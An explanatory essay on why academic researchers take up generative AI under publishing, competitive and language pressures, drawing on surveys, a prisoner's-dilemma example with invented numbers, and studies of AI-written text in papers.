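# Why Researchers Adopt Generative AI Under Pressure, and How Laboratories Limit Its Use

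## The tools, the pressures and how many researchers use AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Academic researchers began using it widely after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they now use it at most stages of their work, from looking for earlier studies to correcting the English of a finished manuscript. Many have doubts about it. Some expect it to fill journals with careless papers, and others worry that they will never properly learn the skills they hand over to it. They use it anyway, in large part because of how universities hire and promote. Some laboratories, journals and funders have begun to limit its use.

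In June 2026 the journal *Nature* published a poll of 1,907 scientists. Almost 48% felt negative towards AI, 30% felt positive and 22% felt neutral. The poll also covered tools such as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and 63% said that the risks of using these tools to analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits. Yet almost 60% believed that they would fall behind without AI tools, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*.

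The last two groups must overlap. If every respondent answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought the risks outweighed the benefits and also expected to fall behind without the tools, and the true share could be close to 60%. These beliefs are compatible. A scientist may distrust an LLM with data but still want one for programming, and a tool can harm a whole field while helping each person who uses it, which is the core of the argument from competition. The poll is good evidence that several hundred scientists hold both beliefs. It is a poor guide to how many scientists dislike AI, because respondents to *Nature* chose to take part, and people with strong feelings about a subject are more likely to do so.

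*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey by three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One mathematician, responding in autumn 2026, had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and wrote, "they are good for my CV, but I am not proud of them".

### What researchers use the tools for

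Developers build an LLM by training it on a very large amount of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model can then edit, summarise, translate, answer questions and write computer programs. It can also produce text that is fluent but false, including references to papers that do not exist.

Researchers mostly use the same AI products as everyone else. When Springer Nature surveyed researchers in March 2026, general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all the tools they mentioned, according to its press release *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Software made for scientific writing or literature searches came well behind.

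Oxford University Press asked more than 2,600 researchers how they use AI tools. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reported that the most common uses were finding existing research (55%), summarising it (46%) and editing the write-up of a study (45%). Just under half used machine translation.

Editing and drafting are easy to confuse. In editing, the researcher has already written a paragraph and asks the model for a corrected or smoother version. In drafting, the model writes the paragraph from the researcher's notes, results or outline. Many researchers work out what they think by writing it down, so a model that drafts for them also takes over some of that thinking.

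The range is even wider for code. A chatbot returns a piece of a program, which the researcher copies, runs and checks. A coding agent is an LLM-based tool that writes a program, runs it and corrects it over many steps with little supervision. A biologist who can't program can use one to run a statistical test on a spreadsheet of measurements and draw a graph, perhaps without knowing what the test assumes. OpenAI (2026) also lists help with simulations and planning experiments among the everyday research uses of its models.

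Some scientists use AI to help choose what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and a contractor, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model to propose one, while those working on a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, a practice that many journals restrict or forbid, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

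All 1,819 users in the study had enrolled in a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, so the study shows how enthusiasts use the tool but provides almost no evidence of how common they are among researchers. Software sorted their messages into categories, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

Scientists also use specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, found that scientists use LLMs for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within one discipline. Worries about lost skills and careless papers are mainly about LLMs. The same study surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, as Alex Glynn of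 the University of Louisville remarked of similar estimates in the OpenAI study.

Researchers who use AI tools do not necessarily trust them. Only 20% of the researchers in the Oxford survey trusted what AI tools produce, and 26% found AI summaries of literature accurate. Four in five said they always cross-check the output, which uses up some of the time the tools save.

### How an academic career works

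A research career usually begins with a doctorate, which takes three to six years or more of supervised research and ends in a thesis. Most people who want to stay then work as postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, on contracts that commonly last one to three years. They may hold several in a row, often in different cities or countries, before they compete seriously for permanent posts. In most fields, far more people want a permanent post than universities will appoint. In the United States, the usual route is the tenure track, a probationary appointment of about six years after which the university either makes the job permanent or ends it. Doctoral students, postdocs and other researchers still learning the work are called trainees, and their supervisor usually controls their project and reference letter.

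At each of these stages, a committee has to compare dozens or hundreds of applicants whose work it has no time to read, so it looks at their lists of publications. To publish a paper, researchers send a manuscript to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists to judge it. This process, called peer review, can take many months and end in rejection. Committees count the published papers, consider the standing of the journals, and look at citations, the number of times that later papers refer to the work. One common measure, the h-index, combines paper and citation counts. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times. Research funders look at much the same record, and their grants pay for the people and equipment needed to produce the next papers.

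Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, based on a survey of 4,003 researchers at US institutions in late 2025, concluded that the peer-reviewed article is still "the coin of the realm", and that researchers value curiosity while their institutions value productivity. The pressure to publish is worse for trainees because their contracts are short. While a professor with a permanent post can let a paper wait a year, a postdoc on a two-year contract has to start applying for the next job about halfway through, with whatever is in print by then.

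AI systems have recently proved many open conjectures in mathematics, and trainees now doubt that they will find another job in the field. In a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of doctoral students and postdocs said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them replied before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on October 6, so trainees may be more pessimistic now. The survey reached 268 people through departmental email lists and word of mouth, and its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous data collection.

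### Four pressures

The first pressure is to "publish or perish". Academic jobs, promotion and grants depend on a steady output of publications, so a tool that makes papers faster to write appeals to anyone whom a committee will judge by how many they have published. It may also raise the number of papers people write, and one of the young mathematicians feared that employers would come to expect dozens of papers "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them".

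Language barriers affect fewer researchers than other pressures do, but affect them more heavily. Most leading international journals publish in English, so non-native English speakers spend extra hours reading and writing, or pay a human editor, before a reviewer considers their science. An LLM can do much of the editing in seconds.

Competitive pressure is the push to use a tool because rivals for the same posts, grants or journal space use it. Scientists feel this pressure as the fear of falling behind that *Nature* recorded. The higher cost of the strongest models adds to it. Only 11% of Springer Nature's respondents had institutional funding for their main AI tool; most used free versions or paid for it themselves. Among 181 mathematicians who answered a question about subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets, 23% had access through a department or university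 and 20% through an adviser or research group. One of them worried that the job market would become a class struggle between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who could not.

Imposter feelings are a capable person's persistent belief that they do not deserve their success and will be exposed. Someone with this fear can ask a chatbot a basic question without a colleague hearing it, which is a relief. They may later see the chatbot's help as another reason they do not deserve their success.

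One person can feel all four pressures, and a doctoral student who writes in a second language and competes for a first postdoc probably does. Still, much AI use needs no such explanation. In the Oxford survey, 64% of researchers called AI beneficial to their research. In a staff survey by the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations, 50.4% of researchers said they used AI to speed up their work (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). One researcher may want speed because a contract is running out and another because formatting a bibliography is dull, but both could say they use AI to save time.

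### How many researchers use AI

The Springer Nature survey of March 2026 is the largest recent one, with 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies and 12 disciplines. Nearly half of the respondents said they frequently used AI to gather information and to edit. Fewer used it to review papers or to decide where to submit them. About 48% of early-career researchers said they frequently used it to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with about 34% of established researchers.

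Those labels cover only the two ends of a career, since "early-career" here means less than three years' experience and "established" means twenty years or more. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* gives no figure for the large group in between, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If nearly half of all respondents are frequent users and 34% of the most senior are, the people in the middle must use AI at least about as much as the newcomers. Frequent use therefore does not seem peculiar to the young. The group that uses AI less is the one with at least twenty years' experience, many of whom have permanent posts and learned to write and program long before the tools existed. Either fact could explain the gap, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate their effects.

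A publisher's survey has other weaknesses. Publishers can most easily reach their own authors and readers, so their surveys tend to miss people who have published little or left research. Researchers with no interest in AI also have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Springer Nature is developing AI products for researchers, and companies use press releases to publicize findings they like. Still, the 14-point gap between early-career and late-career researchers in the same large survey is harder to dismiss than either group's figure, because whatever makes AI users more likely to respond probably applies to both groups.

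Other surveys put use at levels from below half to above four fifths, largely because their questions differ. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reported that 84% of more than 2,400 researchers surveyed by Wiley, another publisher, used AI tools for some purpose in 2025, but only 62% used them for research and publication tasks. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) described an earlier Springer Nature survey of about 1,000 people, in which 69% used AI frequently or occasionally in research or publishing. It is more certain that use is rising than how high it is, and Wiley's 62% was up from 45% a year before. Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers in 113 countries in August and September 2025 and found that 58% had used AI for work, up from 37% in early 2024, according to a digest of its *Confidence in Research Report*.

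The best check on these samples is an anonymous survey from Germany. In June 2024 the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies invited every employee to take part, whatever their interest in AI, and received 6,215 complete responses from researchers. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, 190researchblog's summary of the results, reports that 25.9% of them used AI daily and 22.2% never did. The respondents were broadly representative of the two organisations. Two years later, nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey reported daily use. Some of that increase must be real, because use grew quickly in the surveys that Wiley and Elsevier repeated, but Google's sample was a tenth of the size and drawn from a different population.

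Springer Nature's release gives no regional figures, and the best available are Elsevier's. China had the highest share of researchers who used AI for work, at 69%, compared with 58% worldwide. Attitudes differed more than use did. According to Yicai Global's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research*, 68% of Chinese respondents believed that AI tools give them more choices, compared with 29% of Americans. Researchers in China may well meet less disapproval for using the tools, and they have more to gain from using them to work in English.

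Analyzing the text of published papers provides evidence of AI use that does not depend on who answers a questionnaire. Bu and He estimated how much of the writing in papers probably came from AI and found more of it where the authors worked in non-English-speaking countries, The Scientist reported. Physics World reported the same pattern in its coverage of the study. We would expect this if language pressure leads researchers to use AI. However, Bu and He could not distinguish paragraphs an LLM had polished from those it had written, and almost none of the authors disclosed any use.

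Researchers' use of AI varies at least as much by discipline as by career stage. In the arts and humanities, 35% of respondents to the Oxford survey never used AI tools in their research, compared with 18% in the social sciences and 15% in science, technology and medicine. One respondent, who works on literature, said that research done with AI "wouldn't be my research anymore" and also objected to it on ethical and environmental grounds.

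## The case that competition leaves little choice

Some trainees use AI reluctantly because they fear that refusing would put their careers at risk. One young mathematician surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues felt it would be better if AI had never existed, but wrote, "Those who don't use it will fall behind, so everyone will have to adapt."

The argument rests on the premises that committees reward published output, that AI increases output, and that many rivals already use it. If these are true, a trainee who refuses to use AI may lose a career while doing almost nothing to protect research, because the journals will fill with AI-assisted papers anyway. A person can accept this argument without thinking that AI is good for research.

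### Insecure work and the lack of an alternative

The ecologists Johnson, Simmons and Millard set out this reasoning in *Pressure to publish introduces large-language model risks* (2024), when the tools were much weaker. They noted that, over a ten-year period, researchers who began their careers in 2000 published 2.6 times as many papers as those who began in 1950. Jobs were also scarce, so a researcher might well conclude that an LLM was a "low-risk and high-reward" way to publish more.

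Johnson and colleagues found this conclusion understandable but thought it underestimated the risk. They expected some researchers to try "paper hacking", in which an LLM automates most of a study and the researcher understands little of it. They also pointed out that the rules were unsettled, so a use of AI that journals accepted in 2024 could later damage a researcher's reputation. The models have improved greatly since then, which makes paper hacking more tempting.

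*But what is the alternative?!* (Kieslich and Schmitt, 2025) takes its title from a piece of fiction written at a workshop in December 2024. Eight scholars there, from doctoral students to professors, wrote short scenarios about how AI might affect research in five years' time. In one, a researcher considers working unpaid, spending personal savings on the research, or handing much of it to an AI that will probably make things up. In another, winning a grant in any field means putting AI in the proposal. Kieslich and Schmitt concluded that researchers' use of AI is a symptom of an overburdened system that puts anyone who refuses at a disadvantage. A few invented stories can't show how often researchers face this choice, only that these academics found it easy to imagine.

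Both papers called for changes to the conditions researchers work under, either less reliance on publication metrics or more permanent contracts. Neither put the blame mainly on researchers who give in to the pressure.

Better evidence that the pressure is common comes from software engineering. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 researchers in the field in the summer of 2025. Of these, 55% felt pressure to use generative AI and learn about it to stay relevant, and 58% felt pressure to link their research to it or collaborate with AI researchers. One respondent wrote that a funding proposal has to mention it. A researcher can meet the first demand by subscribing to an AI tool, but meeting the second may require changing what they study. AI is also transforming software engineering itself, so historians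 probably feel less of either pressure.

In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, the head of a laboratory described how the fear spread in spring 2026. At the group's annual retreat, some members used a coding agent to build a complex data-analysis prototype within a day, which shocked the others. The doctoral students were already competing to do important work before their funding ran out. They asked whether anyone would still have the patience to let them learn at their own pace if rivals used AI to produce one result after another, and whether funders would keep paying for training or decide that working without AI cost too much.

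Some of the young mathematicians thought they already faced this disadvantage. A doctoral student who avoided AI to learn to solve problems unaided noted that many students who used it had more publications and might look more appealing to employers. The student could not tell how much of the difference was due to AI, since the same people might have published more anyway, but a hiring committee comparing publication lists cannot tell either.

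One respondent saw using AI as a duty, arguing that taxpayers fund much of mathematics and mathematicians should therefore spend the money efficiently, which includes using appropriate tools. By this argument, researchers would have a reason to use AI beyond keeping up with competitors. However, public money also pays to train researchers, and a student who finishes a project sooner but learns less from it has not clearly made better use of the grant.

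### Two candidates for one post

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can push people into a choice that leaves all of them worse off. Ana and Ben are equally good researchers competing for one post, which is worth 100 to either of them. Anyone who uses AI loses skill worth 10. Each has a 50% chance of getting the post if neither uses AI, or if both do, because it helps them equally. If only one uses it, that person has more papers and an 80% chance, leaving the other with 20%.

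Each candidate's payoff is their chance of the post multiplied by 100, minus 10 if they use AI.

| | Ben does not use AI | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana does not use AI** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 20, Ben 70 |
| **Ana uses AI** | Ana 70, Ben 20 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |

If Ben abstains, Ana gets 50 by abstaining too and 70 by using AI. If Ben uses AI, she gets 20 by abstaining and 40 by using it. She gets 20 more by using AI whatever Ben does, so she uses it. Ben reasons in the same way. They end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had used AI. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

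Ana and Ben both lose because there is still only one post. AI can raise one person's chance of getting it only by lowering the other's, so when both use AI, their chances are the same as if neither had, but both have lost skill.

A promise to abstain would not help much, because either Ana or Ben could raise their own payoff from 50 to 70 by quietly breaking it. The student who avoided AI suspected that people were already understating their use of it in their papers. An enforceable rule would work better, and one mathematician who felt "a competitive pressure" to use AI wanted something close to that. The mathematician would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics, and promised to follow strictly any norms the whole field could agree on.

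The result depends on AI doing its users more harm than good. Suppose it also adds 25 in value for each user, through better research, new knowledge or free evenings. If both use it, each now gets 65, which is 50 plus 25 minus 10. Ana and Ben each still use AI whatever the other does, but both are now better off than if neither had used it, so there is no trap. The added value can't be a better chance of the post, because that advantage disappears when both use AI.

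Some researchers report such benefits. One mathematician could now understand papers much faster, without waiting to meet an adviser about each question. Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited by the solutions, but missed the struggle that leads to deep understanding. It is hard to say whether this person gained more than they lost.

Some researchers also lose more than others by using AI. A professor who learned to prove theorems decades ago loses little by giving a routine step to an LLM, while a new doctoral student may lose a lot. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous student argued that established mathematicians can direct AI well because of the judgement they gained from years of hard problems, and asked how trainees would ever gain it.

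Suppose Ana loses 35 in skill by using AI, while Ben still loses only 10. Ben uses it. Ana gets 20 by abstaining and 15 by using it, so she abstains, and Ben has an 80% chance of the post. This competition favours whoever loses less skill by using AI, or cares less about losing it. The example leaves out the option of quitting, but the anonymous student decided to leave academia after the doctorate because mathematics felt like it was turning into a different profession, not because of job security.

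*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) presents a more elaborate model for economics, where many people now spend a few years as research assistants before applying for a doctorate. The number of doctoral places is fixed. When AI makes all the assistants more productive, more of them have strong applications, so each strong application is less likely to succeed. The assistants can end up worse off despite producing more. This theoretical result depends heavily on the fixed number of places, but that assumption is realistic. Wang cites research on the five leading economics journals, which received nearly twice as many submissions a year in the early 2010s as in the 1970s and published fewer articles. Their acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%, long before LLMs could have contributed.

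Neither model includes the effects on people who were not competing for the post. Careless AI-assisted papers waste reviewers' and readers' time, while useful discoveries benefit others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), which grew out of a debate mainly among economists and innovation scholars, describes a conflict between the private and social returns to AI use.

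### How the stakes rose in 2026

Until recently, researchers mostly used AI to write papers or code for work whose main ideas were their own. In 2026 AI began to supply the main ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May an LLM disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and by October hundreds of other results had followed. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that LLMs can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

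In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that AI had settled it. He added that open problems were being solved so fast that he could not write about each one.

The most important case for the argument from competition concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a map of towns and the price of building each possible road between them, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method of finding it that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map. One known method came extremely close, and another was fast enough but relied on random choices. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method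 that meets both conditions.

They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Aaronson quoted this statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and mentioned that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

Many postdoctoral contracts last two years. A postdoc who had spent one on this problem without solving it might have had nothing to show an employer, and would then have watched three other people publish a solution that came mostly from an AI model. Other researchers also moved quickly. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, appeared the same month and already cited the spanning-tree result. It acknowledges help from two OpenAI models with some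 of the proofs and with the writing.

Young mathematicians now worry that somebody will "scoop" them by publishing the same result first and taking the credit. One laboratory had agreed to work on a problem with little AI involvement, and showed its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student. The student later sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of its problems, having never mentioned a plan to try this. Other respondents no longer list open questions at the end of their papers, or share less of their unfinished work. One said partial results had become impossible to publish because somebody might solve the whole problem first.

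Refusing AI therefore puts a researcher at a greater disadvantage than it did when AI mainly polished prose. In the example, suppose that a lone user's chance of the post rises from 80% to 95%, and an abstainer's falls from 20% to 5%. Ana, who would lose 35 in skill by using AI, abstained before. If Ben uses AI, she now gets 5 by abstaining and 15 by using it too, so she gives in. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a larger advantage can lead people to use AI even when they have good reasons to refuse.

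However, using AI protects Ana only against competitors like Ben. The day Khanna and his colleagues posted their paper, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture about algebraic computation, a major open problem since the late 1970s. A trainee with an AI subscription can't expect to reach a result before either company. One mathematician whom AI had helped to work on several projects at once had become more pessimistic, because AI might soon surpass people at choosing and formulating problems too. Etingof and Gerovitch argued that mathematicians should concentrate on understanding and communicating mathematics rather than try to compete with machines in producing theorems.

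The rewards for AI-assisted results may also shrink as more people produce them. In late November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that a certain kind of quantum proof system needs only two messages to reach its full power. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in its field, but that he now had to remind himself it had happened, and that the use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow". This is only one reader's reaction, but it fits Wang's model, in which the same achievement earns less once everyone can produce more.

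A committee might even stop trusting such achievements. Lemire (2026) wrote in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If that is right, a good thesis no longer shows much about its author, and committees have a reason to judge people by something else. If they did, the first assumption behind the argument from competition would no longer hold. Trainees can't count on that change yet. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of the young mathematicians surveyed expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post.

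Mathematics is an extreme case, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. An ecologist with the best available model still has to wait until spring to count nesting birds. In most fields, AI speeds up the reading, coding and writing around the research more than the research itself, so researchers who refuse it are probably at less of a disadvantage than mathematicians who refuse it.

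### Refilled time and the marketing of fear

Even if AI saves researchers time, they may not get to keep it. University Affairs' *GenAI is in — so why are we still burnt out?* objects that, where institutions value quantity, researchers have to spend that time producing more or fall behind colleagues who are better with the tools. The article gives no measurements, but one of the young mathematicians described a similar, growing pressure to work and produce "lots of results just to hopefully stay in math now".

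A defender of AI use can accept all this as a good reason to wish that everyone would use AI less. It still gives one person little reason to stop alone, because a department that comes to expect more papers will expect them from people who don't use AI too. The objection does more to weaken the hope that AI adds enough value to make up for what people lose from its use. Free evenings were part of the 25 that got Ana and Ben out of the trap. If they have to spend those evenings writing extra papers to keep up with each other, AI may add less than the 10 they lose from its use, and they are back in the trap. Scientists' estimates of the hours AI saves them don't measure whether they keep those hours.

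Some of the saved time does seem to improve the work. One mathematician spent less time on the details of arguments and more on how they fit together, which is a benefit even if working hours stay the same. University Affairs also acknowledges that AI could reduce workloads, provided that institutions do not use it to raise the publication rate they expect.

In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, the astrophysicist François Rincon (2026) objected to the fear of falling behind that *Nature*'s poll recorded. He called OpenAI's October release of mathematical results aggressive marketing aimed at a profession full of competition for prizes and grants. He read the release as a message to researchers to use the company's tools or disappear. He also blamed his colleagues for spreading the fear. Within a week, he had about five conversations with established physicists, mathematicians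 and astronomers who kept returning to the risk of being left behind, while several younger scientists confided how sick they felt about AI taking over in their departments. He compared AI users to athletes who ruin their health by taking drugs to win.

A mathematician who worries that a rival with AI will solve their problem first has reasons beyond advertising, even though AI companies gain when researchers believe that they can't work without a subscription. Aaronson told his readers that they could despise the companies as much as they liked, as long as they did not deny that AI was solving major open problems. The companies had repeatedly backed up their results with computer-checked proofs.

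Rincon's objection is stronger in fields where nobody knows how much AI helps a career. Suppose that a lone user's true chance of the post is only 55%, and the abstainer's is 45%. Ana would then do better to abstain, getting 50 instead of 45 if Ben abstained, and 45 instead of 40 if he used AI. But if marketing had convinced them both that the chances were 80% and 20%, they would both use it, and each would lose 10 without improving their chances. The argument from competition therefore depends on how large the advantage really is, which studies of researchers' output and careers only partly establish.

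The comparison with doping fits the original example well, since athletes who all take drugs damage their health and still compete for the same number of medals. It also suggests that an appeal to conscience may not be enough, because an athlete who stops alone is likely to lose.

Rincon addressed his letter to tenured colleagues, who have a weaker excuse than trainees. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, similarly wrote that junior mathematicians had every right to take their time over the upheaval, but that senior ones should "snap out of it" and act. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, agreed that senior academics owe their students a plan. Professors do compete for grants, and their trainees need publications, but a tenured professor will not lose their job for publishing more slowly.

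Some of the pressure on trainees comes from these professors. One respondent's adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left less time to learn things slowly. Another respondent had seen professors push AI on students who wanted to use it less, and send students to AI when they asked for a person's help. Ana can't make Ben give up AI, but her supervisor could reduce the pressure on her by no longer telling her to use it.

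## The case that AI removes an unfair cost of writing in English

Researchers who work in English as a second language can argue for AI use more positively than as a concession to competition. Before LLMs, they lost time and publications because they were less fluent in English, which has little to do with the quality of their science. A chatbot can now make up much of that difference almost for free. If they are right, a rule that forbids AI to everyone restores an unearned advantage to native speakers.

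### The cost before LLMs

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 researchers in ecology, conservation biology and related fields between June and October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were of eight nationalities, from British to Nepali, which the team sorted by each country's average English proficiency and income. All had published at least one paper in English as first author, the person who usually does most of the work and the writing.

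The team asked participants how long they had spent reading the last paper they read and drafting the last one they wrote, because people can remember real tasks better than they can estimate hypothetical ones. These results compare the times of researchers who had published only one paper in English with those of native speakers.

| | Extra time to read a paper | Extra time to write a first draft | Have had a paper rejected over its English |
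|---|---|---|---|
| **Native English speakers** | – | – | 14.4% |
| **Non-native, countries with moderate proficiency** | 46.6% | 50.6% | 38.1% |
| **Non-native, countries with low proficiency** | 90.8% | 29.8% | 35.9% |

For researchers from the low-proficiency countries, the reading delay was about 40 minutes a paper. Someone who reads 200 papers a year, the average for American academics, would lose 19 working days to it. These researchers lost less time in writing than the group with better English, but the margins of error overlap, so the two groups may not differ. Across all career stages, about 42% of non-native speakers said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3.4% of native speakers.

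One in seven native speakers had also had a paper rejected over its English, which suggests that reviewers sometimes blame the English when prose is grammatical but unclear. The survey relied on respondents' memories and could not reach people who had already left research because of language. Experienced non-native speakers drafted papers as fast as native speakers, which may be because they had caught up or because those who never did had left research.

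Even a very selective university has a similar gap. The MIT Writing and Communication Center's *Graduate Communication Survey* (2023) collected 995 complete responses from graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February and March 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Grunwald (2024), in *Non-Native English-Speaking Graduate Students Still Face Significant Disadvantages*, reported that almost 30% of non-native speakers said slow or inefficient writing had significantly affected their performance, compared with 20% of native speakers. About 13% of non-native speakers rated their academic writing as weak or very weak, compared with 4.5% of native speakers. Only about one student in seven answered the survey, and those who struggle with writing may have been more likely to respond. Academic writing is also hard for many native speakers, but working in a second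 language makes it harder.

*Science over language*, a 2024 plea to journals, also cites evidence that reviewers often rate a study as weaker research when its English falls short of native fluency. An author who lacks that fluency can't easily tell whether a paper was rejected because of the experiment or the prose.

### Editing that used to take money or friends

Researchers could get help with their English before AI, but who got it depended on where they worked. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, tended to ask someone to check their English as a favour, while Japanese researchers tended to pay a professional service. Those from Bangladesh and Nepal, where incomes and English proficiency are both low, had neither kind of help for most of their papers.

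An LLM is a cheap substitute for both a friend who proofreads and an editing service, and researchers can use it at any hour, as often as they need. For these reasons, Amano and colleagues urged journals and universities to allow appropriate use of AI for English proofreading. They also hoped that AI translation would help with reading, which matters because researchers from countries with low English proficiency needed more extra time for reading than for writing.

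This changes the competition between Ana and Ben, the two invented candidates for one post worth 100. Suppose that Ana has a 35% chance when neither uses AI, only because she writes in her second language, and that each has a 50% chance when both use it. Both still lose skill worth 10 by using AI. Ana's payoff rises from 35 to 40, while Ben's falls from 65 to 40. She gains at his expense, but only because AI removes an advantage that his first language gave him. Whether she gains depends on how much of her handicap AI removes. If it raised her chance only to 44%, her payoff would be 34, slightly less than the 35 she would have under a ban.

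Few researchers object to using AI to edit a paper. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers, 90% considered it appropriate in some way, according to the MIT Communication Lab's *The Cost of Generative AI* (2025). Authors who declare that they used AI mostly describe similar purposes. Xu (2025) found 168 declarations among 8,859 articles, and 51% of the declarations gave readability as the purpose, while 22% gave grammar. However, fewer than 2% of the articles carried a declaration, and polishing is the easiest use to admit to.

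An LLM does much less for a researcher who has to speak. About half of the early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers in Amano's survey often or always avoided giving talks in English because of the language. At MIT, 31% of non-native speakers said that anxiety about speaking had significantly affected their performance, compared with 20% for writing. Working in English can also make it harder to work in one's first language. In a survey of philosophers described in Daily Nous' *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy* (2025), almost 90% of non-native speakers said it had interfered with their ability to do philosophy in their own language. One of the organisers, a German who had spent nearly a decade in English-speaking countries, often froze when German colleagues asked what he worked on. AI could conceivably help with this by letting people write in their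 own language first and translate afterwards.

### Who has taken up AI writing

If AI removes an unfair burden of writing in English, the researchers who bear most of that burden should be the keenest to use it. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,059,622 biomedical papers that journals accepted between 2021 and 2024. Bu and He worked on this study and had earlier found more AI writing in papers from non-English-speaking countries, so the study extends their result more than it independently confirms it.

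The method estimates what share of a paper's sentences came from AI without classifying individual sentences. It starts from two statistical descriptions of scientific prose, one of human writing and one of AI writing. A given sentence has probability P under the first and Q under the second. If a share α of the paper is AI-written, the probability of that sentence is (1 − α)P + αQ. The computer then finds the value of α that makes the paper's sentences as a whole most probable. Many sentences with wording typical of AI raise α, while a few that occur by chance make little difference. In earlier tests, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

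Liu and colleagues applied this to introductions and discussions, where authors have the most freedom in how they write. In papers from non-English-speaking countries, the estimated share of AI sentences rose from 3.8% before ChatGPT to 19.3% by the end of the period. In papers from English-speaking countries, it rose from 5.7% to 17.1%. The average increase was 2 percentage points larger in the non-English-speaking countries after adjusting for the journal, the subfield and several features of each paper.

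The pattern was clearer when they ranked countries by English proficiency. AI writing tended to increase more in countries with lower proficiency (rank correlation −0.65). Its average share grew by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which has the best English of any non-English-speaking country in the ranking, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranked 91st.

The title's claim about less established scientists needs more qualification. Liu and colleagues looked separately at first authors and corresponding authors, who usually lead the project. Among corresponding authors, AI writing grew faster for those with fewer publications, fewer citations or a shorter career, wherever they worked. Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, who probably do most of the drafting, those differences nearly disappeared. Less-cited first authors increased their use by only half a point more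 than highly cited ones, and the gaps by career length and number of publications were not statistically significant. The study also counts anyone within 15 years of their first publication as "junior", which includes many professors. For both first and corresponding authors, AI writing grew faster among those at universities outside the world's top 100.

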